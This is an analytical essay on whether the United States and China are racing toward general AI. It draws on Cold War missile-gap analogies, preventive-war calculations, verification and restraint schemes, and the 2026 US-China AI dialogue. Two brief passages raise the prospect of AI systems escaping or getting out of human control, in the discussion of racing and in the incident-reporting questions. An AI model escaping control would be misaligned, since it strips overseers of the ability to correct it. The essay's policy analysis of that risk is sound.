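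Some of what the United States built made a war less likely. Polaris submarines and missiles in protected silos were hard to destroy in a first strike, so American leaders had less reason to fire early. The Air Force successfully resisted a proposal to put its bombers in underground shelters. It said the shelters would cost too much, but Kaplan suspects it preferred to spend the money on more bombers. Two crash programmes that cost the same can therefore affect a crisis very differently.

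### A Manhattan Project for AI

Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to general AI. The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was also a response to a feared breakthrough, as scientists who had fled the Nazis warned that Germany might build a bomb first. By late 1944 American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near one, but the project continued, and in 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

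US officials have since adopted the language of a race. According to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the White House referred to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance" when it asked Congress in March 2026 to limit state regulation. In May, President Trump postponed an order on voluntary safety reviews because he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if the United States did not win in AI, "then it's game over".

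Companies have made the case too. In May 2026 Anthropic urged the government to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. That is several times the three-to-seven-month gaps that testers have measured between the best closed models and the leading open ones, many of which are Chinese. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, much as Lanphier's employer stood to gain from a large Soviet missile force. This interest is a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake, though it does not make the argument wrong.

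Unlike Americans in 1960, who thought they were falling behind in missiles when they were ahead, American leaders today say openly that they are ahead in AI and fear losing the lead. An accurate count of each side's chips would therefore calm them less than an accurate missile count would have calmed Americans in 1960.

### Is China racing?

China is competing in AI. Its companies build some of the best open models, its navy is developing sensors whose data AI could combine, and its security firms are training AI to counter American hacking models such as Mythos. These efforts do not show whether the Chinese government is trying to reach general AI or superintelligence before the United States.

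Rendall and colleagues doubt that a race to superintelligence is under way. They do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest that it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that Americans and people associated with them had almost entirely created the story of such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States has not raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

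Ferguson assumes that the two countries are racing. He notes that China is behind in advanced chips and leading models but ahead in electricity generation and in how fast it can build data centres. These strengths would help China in a race, but they do not show that it has entered one, since a country might build power stations and data centres quickly for many other reasons. Inferring a race from them confuses what China could do with what it is doing, the same mistake American politicians made about Soviet missiles.

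The weakness in the sceptics' case is that a secret programme would leave little trace in speeches and policy papers. But Inlow's method of asking what else a large programme would require is still useful, because a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. A sudden diversion of chips from Chinese companies to the state, or the disappearance of leading researchers, would be better evidence than a speech about technological strength. The method works much less well for a narrow system, which could fit in an ordinary building. On the public evidence, China is working hard to catch up, but there is little sign of a national crash programme for general AI.

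### The arguments for and against racing

Even if the United States is not sure that China is racing, a lead could be very valuable if there is even a modest chance that China will reach general AI first and use it to dominate others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would also make AI safer, because the United States could use part of it to make its systems reliable and could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The missile gap offers some support for racing without certainty, since the Soviet Union eventually built the large force that Americans had expected too early, and a country that waited for proof might have started too late.

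Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China lets the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first and Washington cares about safety once it has won. Racing would also leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. They worry that AI more capable than people could escape human control, a danger that a larger missile force never posed. A government that feared defeat more than losing control of AI might accept a high risk of losing control, and so might its rival.

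The most serious objection is that racing could create the threat it is supposed to meet. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if it believes the United States is racing. American leaders say in speeches and strategies that they are, so Chinese officials can form that belief without spies. In the missile example, a mistake by one side was enough to cause the spiral.

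Ferguson thinks Beijing's insecurity is already rational. He suggests that Xi Jinping might act before the American lead grows, most likely by taking control of the waters around Taiwan and thereby of the island's chip factories. China might begin by collecting customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist. Ferguson is speculating about Xi's thinking, and such a move could leave China with idle factories. But the scenario shows how trying to keep an AI lead could give the other side a reason for preventive action against Taiwan's chip factories, which are much easier to reach than software.

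The case for a government crash programme for general AI is weak on present evidence. Aschenbrenner is right that a lead could be useful, but the United States already has one, and the measured gaps suggest it would be hard to extend. An openly declared race would put more pressure on China without making the lead secure.

With narrow AI, the effects of a crash programme depend more on what a government builds. If Russia could track British submarines, a British tracker would threaten Russian submarines and give Moscow a new reason for alarm, without making Britain's own submarines harder to find. Quieter submarines and decoys would address the danger directly, as would new ciphers if the fear were codebreaking. Cyber programmes are harder to classify, because a model that finds flaws for a navy to repair can also find them in a rival's network, and the rival can't see how the model is being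 used.

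## Measures that make a feared breakthrough less dangerous

A quieter submarine or a new cipher protects a state if the feared breakthrough is real, and wastes only money if it is not. Governments can also make an intelligence report less likely to lead to a nuclear alert by making false beliefs rarer, promising not to exploit an advantage, or giving their leaders more time to decide.

### Showing a rival what an AI system can do

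The simplest way to correct a rival's belief about an AI system is to publish what the system has found. When a company publishes a software flaw together with a fix, everyone can install the fix, so rivals have one less thing to fear. However, the company's own government loses a way into other networks. Publication can also backfire if attackers read the report before users install the fix. Telling the software's maker privately first reduces that danger, but a government that isn't told may then suspect the worst, as some Chinese analysts did over Project Glasswing.

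Proving a capability may give it away, as a navy would do by naming the position of a rival's submarine. A state that could break RSA could reveal less by letting its rival choose a 600-digit public key and then publishing the key's two prime factors. The rival would check the answer with one multiplication and learn nothing about the method. But the rival would then change its ciphers, and the state would lose most of its advantage. A state planning a surprise attack would not accept that loss, so willingness to disclose is some evidence of peaceful intentions.

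A state still cannot prove that it lacks a capability, but a worried government's belief does not have to fall to zero. It only has to fall below the level at which the government would act. Let $b$ be the government's belief that the capability exists, and $d$ the chance that inspectors would find it if it did. If they search and find nothing, the belief should fall to

$$b' = \frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d) + (1-b)}$$

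The intelligence agency that counted one cause three times put the probability of a submarine tracker at 77 percent. The table shows how that estimate should change if an inspection finds nothing.

| Chance that inspectors would find a real tracker | Belief after they find nothing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 75% |
| 30% | 70% |
| 56% | 60% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 99% | 3% |

In the two-period model of preventive war, an attack was worthwhile only if belief in the feared breakthrough exceeded 60 percent. Inspectors with a slightly better than even chance of success could therefore prevent that war without conclusive proof. They would do much less to stop a crash programme, which in the earlier example was worthwhile at any belief above 2 percent.

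Inspections can fail to reassure a suspicious government because it makes its own estimate of $d$. Officials who assume the weapon is well hidden, as officials in Washington did before the invasion of Iraq, will not change their minds no matter how many sites inspectors find empty.

### Outside tests, verification and crisis lines

Independent testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, already help governments check companies' claims. Two rival states could also agree on how to test models, so that each could interpret the other's published scores. This would cost little, but no navy would hand over its submarine-tracking system for testing, and good test methods might also help a rival improve its systems.

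Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, propose rules that make military AI recognisable, instead of limits on how much of it a state can have. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would enforce common standards that let outsiders tell military systems from civilian ones. The standards might require separate hardware or a watermark that inspectors could verify. Companies would have reason to join because governments might pay more for compliant products and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets.

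Such a scheme could prevent some false alarms about innocent data centres. It would do little about a secret program in a naval laboratory, since a state trying to hide the program would not mark it. Members would also have to let one another check the markings, and a government that regards its rival's companies as arms of the state may not trust them to comply.

A crisis line is cheaper and needs no inspectors. After Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, in June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the fighting. Soviet officers could compare his message with the aircraft's movements, which made the message easier to believe. A message such as "that program in your network is not ours" is much harder to check, because a guilty state would send it too. Crisis lines are most useful when the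 sender can point to something the receiver can examine, such as a faulty router or a published patch.

Direct communication in a crisis also depends on the other side answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

### Would faster development bring clarity?

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that the most dangerous time is the "extended period of technological ambiguity" before general AI arrives, when states know little about one another's abilities and plans and can easily miscalculate. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten that period and give governments a common understanding of the risks. She also expects general AI to become a kind of "cognitive infrastructure" that could help states predict one another's behaviour and avoid misunderstandings.

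Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks the speed itself is the danger, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. He forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work on computers and would make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop.

A calculation shows where they disagree. Suppose that ambiguity brings a 2 percent chance of war each year (an invented figure). Over ten years, the total risk is about 18 percent. Shortening the period to five years cuts it to about 10 percent, but if the faster pace also doubles the yearly risk, the total returns to about 18 percent. Kreps is right only if speed shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

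The evidence so far favours Brundage, at least for narrow systems. Kreps's argument requires progress to be open as well as fast, but when AI companies made rapid progress against existing ciphers in 2026, the American government asked them to pause the work and the companies kept their methods secret. The arrival of one narrow capability also does not end the ambiguity, because a rival can start to worry about the next. In the three-period version of the preventive-war model, a sudden fall in a state's chance of winning led it to attack, but the same fall spread over two steps did not.

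### Promising not to use an advantage

Even a well-informed state may attack if it fears what a stronger rival will do later. Karl Mueller's chapter for Kreps and colleagues divides the ways of averting an attack on an AI programme into defences that would make the attack fail, threats of retaliation, and reassurance or rewards that make peace more attractive. Threats work badly against sabotage that the attacker can deny, which makes reassurance more valuable.

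Patell and Guest apply the idea of reassurance to the extreme case in which the United States alone has powerful general AI. Under their strategy of *restraint*, the United States would commit not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it could easily do so. A promise alone would not solve the commitment problem, because adversaries could not be sure the United States would keep it.

One remedy is to attach a cost to the promise. The political scientist Kai Quek classifies such costs by when the state incurs them and whether it can avoid them by behaving well. The examples below, adapted to narrow AI, are only illustrations.

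| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **It pays now** | *Sunk cost*: it scraps a ship built to track a rival's submarines | *Reducible cost*: it pays a deposit that it recovers by keeping its word |
| **It pays later** | *Instalment cost*: it funds foreign inspectors for many years | *Tying hands*: it makes a public promise and suffers a penalty for breaking it |

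A promise is believable only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. In the two-period example, the declining state would keep the peace if it could count on 0.3 of tomorrow's prize, but when tomorrow came, its stronger rival would concede only 0.1. A penalty worth a little more than 0.2 would make the promise of 0.3 believable. If general AI let a state dominate everyone, the gain might be fifty times as large, and no ordinary loss of reputation would match it. Patell and Guest add that American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Foreign governments can punish a broken promise only if they still have the power to do so.

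They therefore also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that would make domination very difficult or impossible. A narrow example would be publishing a cipher's weakness so that everyone could replace the cipher. The owner could not later take that knowledge back. Removing hydrophones from a rival's coastal waters would be a weaker guarantee because a navy could put them back, though the rival might notice.

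Patell and Guest's more practical options include diplomacy, limits on what AI hardware can be used to build, and rules on who may use a system and how. They also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a *model specification*, the document that describes how an AI model should behave. The model's owner could change the document or train another copy without it, so a foreign government would want some way to check. The more speculative options include escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically.

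Patell and Guest do not think these measures could fully reassure an adversary that was certain of both America's coming dominance and its hostile intentions. They are more hopeful about an adversary with realistic doubts. In the earlier example, a government was 80 percent sure of each of three steps and so 51 percent sure of all three. The last step was that the rival would use its power to threaten the state's survival. If restraint lowered the government's confidence in that step to 40 percent, its confidence in all three would fall to about 26 percent. Restraint also has to last only as long as the advantage, so an adversary that expects to catch up in two years does not need a permanent guarantee.

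Patell and Guest argue that the United States would make such promises for its own sake, because even a war it won would be extremely costly. This is their answer to American critics who might call the promises a concession. A harder problem is that such a promise binds the government, while private companies develop most American AI. Adversaries may not see the distinction, however. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

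Like reputation, these measures should work better for narrow AI, because the weaker state can still punish a broken promise. The hardest part is checking that promises are kept. If a government promises not to follow a rival's submarines, the rival's crews may never know whether it is following them.

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests a different promise, that the United States and China would not attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to suffice, and treats the pledge as a base for other measures. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would seem like the last chance to attack. He writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching,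 though he wrote this before Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Beijing.

### Making forces and networks harder to disarm

States depend less on each other's promises when they can survive a broken one. Frelinger and Mueller base their AGI Rideout strategy on this idea. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to general AI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They compare it with the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

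Resilience weakens both sides' reasons to strike first. In the earlier crisis example, a state with exposed forces had reason to strike first once it was 65 percent sure of an attack. If resilience cut its loss from an enemy strike from 100 units to 80, the state would have to be 81 percent sure before it had reason to strike. The enemy would gain less by striking, too. Mazarr also prefers resilience to mutual sabotage, because resilience is closer to the survivable forces that nuclear deterrence relies on.

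Forces that can survive an attack take a long time to build. Britain began building HMS Dreadnought, the first of its new missile submarines, in 2016 and expects it to enter service in the early 2030s. AI models improve within months, so a hull designed to evade today's sonar programs may face very different ones by its first patrol. If a rival had a usable system for tracking submarines in three years and a new submarine took 15 years to build, the old submarines would be exposed for 12 years.

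Other defences may be ready sooner than new submarines. A navy can change its patrol routes and speeds at once, and produce decoys within a few years. It can also run the best available tracking software on recordings of its own submarines, find the sounds that give them away and repair the noisiest pumps. These tests are less reliable if the rival's progress depends on recordings or sensors that the navy does not know about, because the navy would then be using the wrong data.

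A government can protect its nuclear command networks by separating them from the internet and from the networks that run conventional operations. An ordinary spying operation is then less likely to stray into a nuclear system. Separation is expensive, because the armed forces can no longer save money by sharing satellites and cables, and it slows updates. It can still fail because of an infected spare part or a careless technician. A network that is too hard to reach could also delay a genuine order, which might tempt leaders to delegate launch authority.

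In encryption, defenders aim to replace a cipher before a rival can benefit from breaking it. Engineers can design devices so that a software update installs a new cipher, or use an old and a new cipher together so that an attacker has to break both. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of having a secret weakness, the chance that both did would be 0.25 percent. The drawbacks are longer messages, more complicated software and an update system that is itself an attractive target.

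Some kinds of resilience conflict with openness. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure so that one strike cannot destroy it all, but a rival that cannot find a programme may imagine it is more dangerous than it is. Nuclear navies face a similar problem, and they disclose how many missile submarines they have while keeping their positions secret. An AI programme could similarly disclose its purpose and total computing power but not the location of its backups. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can count copies of a program the way they can count submarines in port from satellite images.

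Defences that could also help a state attack, such as submarine-hunting drones, recreate the security dilemma, so decoys, backup communications and better ciphers are safer choices.

### Human control and more time to decide

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the American account quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). The United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment in a 2022 joint paper, to human control over actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are party to neither statement.

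The difference in wording matters because a president who personally orders a launch has kept control over the decision, even if an AI system produced the false warning that led to it. The Soviet Perimeter system would arguably have met the 2024 standard too, because a few officers in a bunker had to act before it could launch anything.

Such statements are easy to make, since no nuclear state openly wants a machine to start a war. That also makes them weak signals, and no outsider can check whether an officer is thinking or simply approving a computer's recommendation. But officers and officials can cite them when they object to automation, and a state can use them to tell a rival that it would not be the only one showing restraint.

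Longer decision times would do more to prevent a mistaken launch. If each independent check of a warning took four minutes and caught 80 percent of false alarms, three checks would take 12 minutes and miss less than 1 percent. The extra time would help much less if all three checks used the same satellite data.

A government can gain time by giving up launch on warning, or by storing warheads away from its missiles, as China did with most of its arsenal for decades. But it may then lose weapons it could have fired. In a crisis, both sides may also hurry to put stored warheads back on their missiles, and each may mistake the other's haste for preparation to attack. Leaders will accept slower procedures only if they are confident that enough of their forces would survive an attack. A state convinced that a rival's AI has found its submarines will probably adopt faster launch procedures instead.

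### What the United States and China had agreed by late 2026

Under Trump and Xi, AI talks started again inside the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within that framework, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (Officials of the two countries had also met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.)

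During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, quotes both official versions of the agreement, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Both governments expected the next exchange by the end of November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

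The incident channel still lacked rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed questions the two sides had to settle in the November talks: what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. Its examples were AI models that escape or get out of control. A state that found an unexplained program in its early-warning network would have to use the military lines unless the channel also covered attacks.

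The governments also wanted somewhat different things. China's foreign ministry was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

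Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording was loose. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he speaks first of "any military decisions" and then only of major operations. In the same interview he called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

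The two leaders also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The Korea Times (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the three reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no arms control talks. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces had expired in February. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the new dialogue had no date, venue or agenda, whereas Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had welcomed an agreement in 1987 to open nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals.

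| Subject | What the United States and China had agreed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions | Human control, in November 2024 | How either side could check |
| AI dialogue | To hold another exchange by the end of November 2026 | Whether it took place |
| AI incidents | To set up a direct channel | Which incidents to report, and how fast |
| Other military uses of AI | Human involvement, by Bessent's account | The exact wording and how it would work |
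| Nuclear risks | To hold a dialogue, together with Russia | Date, venue and agenda |

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, an article on the Chinese news site Caixin still described the AI dialogue as due that month. The article, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Lonergan regards the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control. They have no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power. That makes them easier to agree on but mostly limits them to correcting mistaken beliefs. They would not make a submarine harder to find or bind a future leader to restraint. Their value in a crisis will depend on details that officials had yet to settle, such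 as who answers the line at night. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
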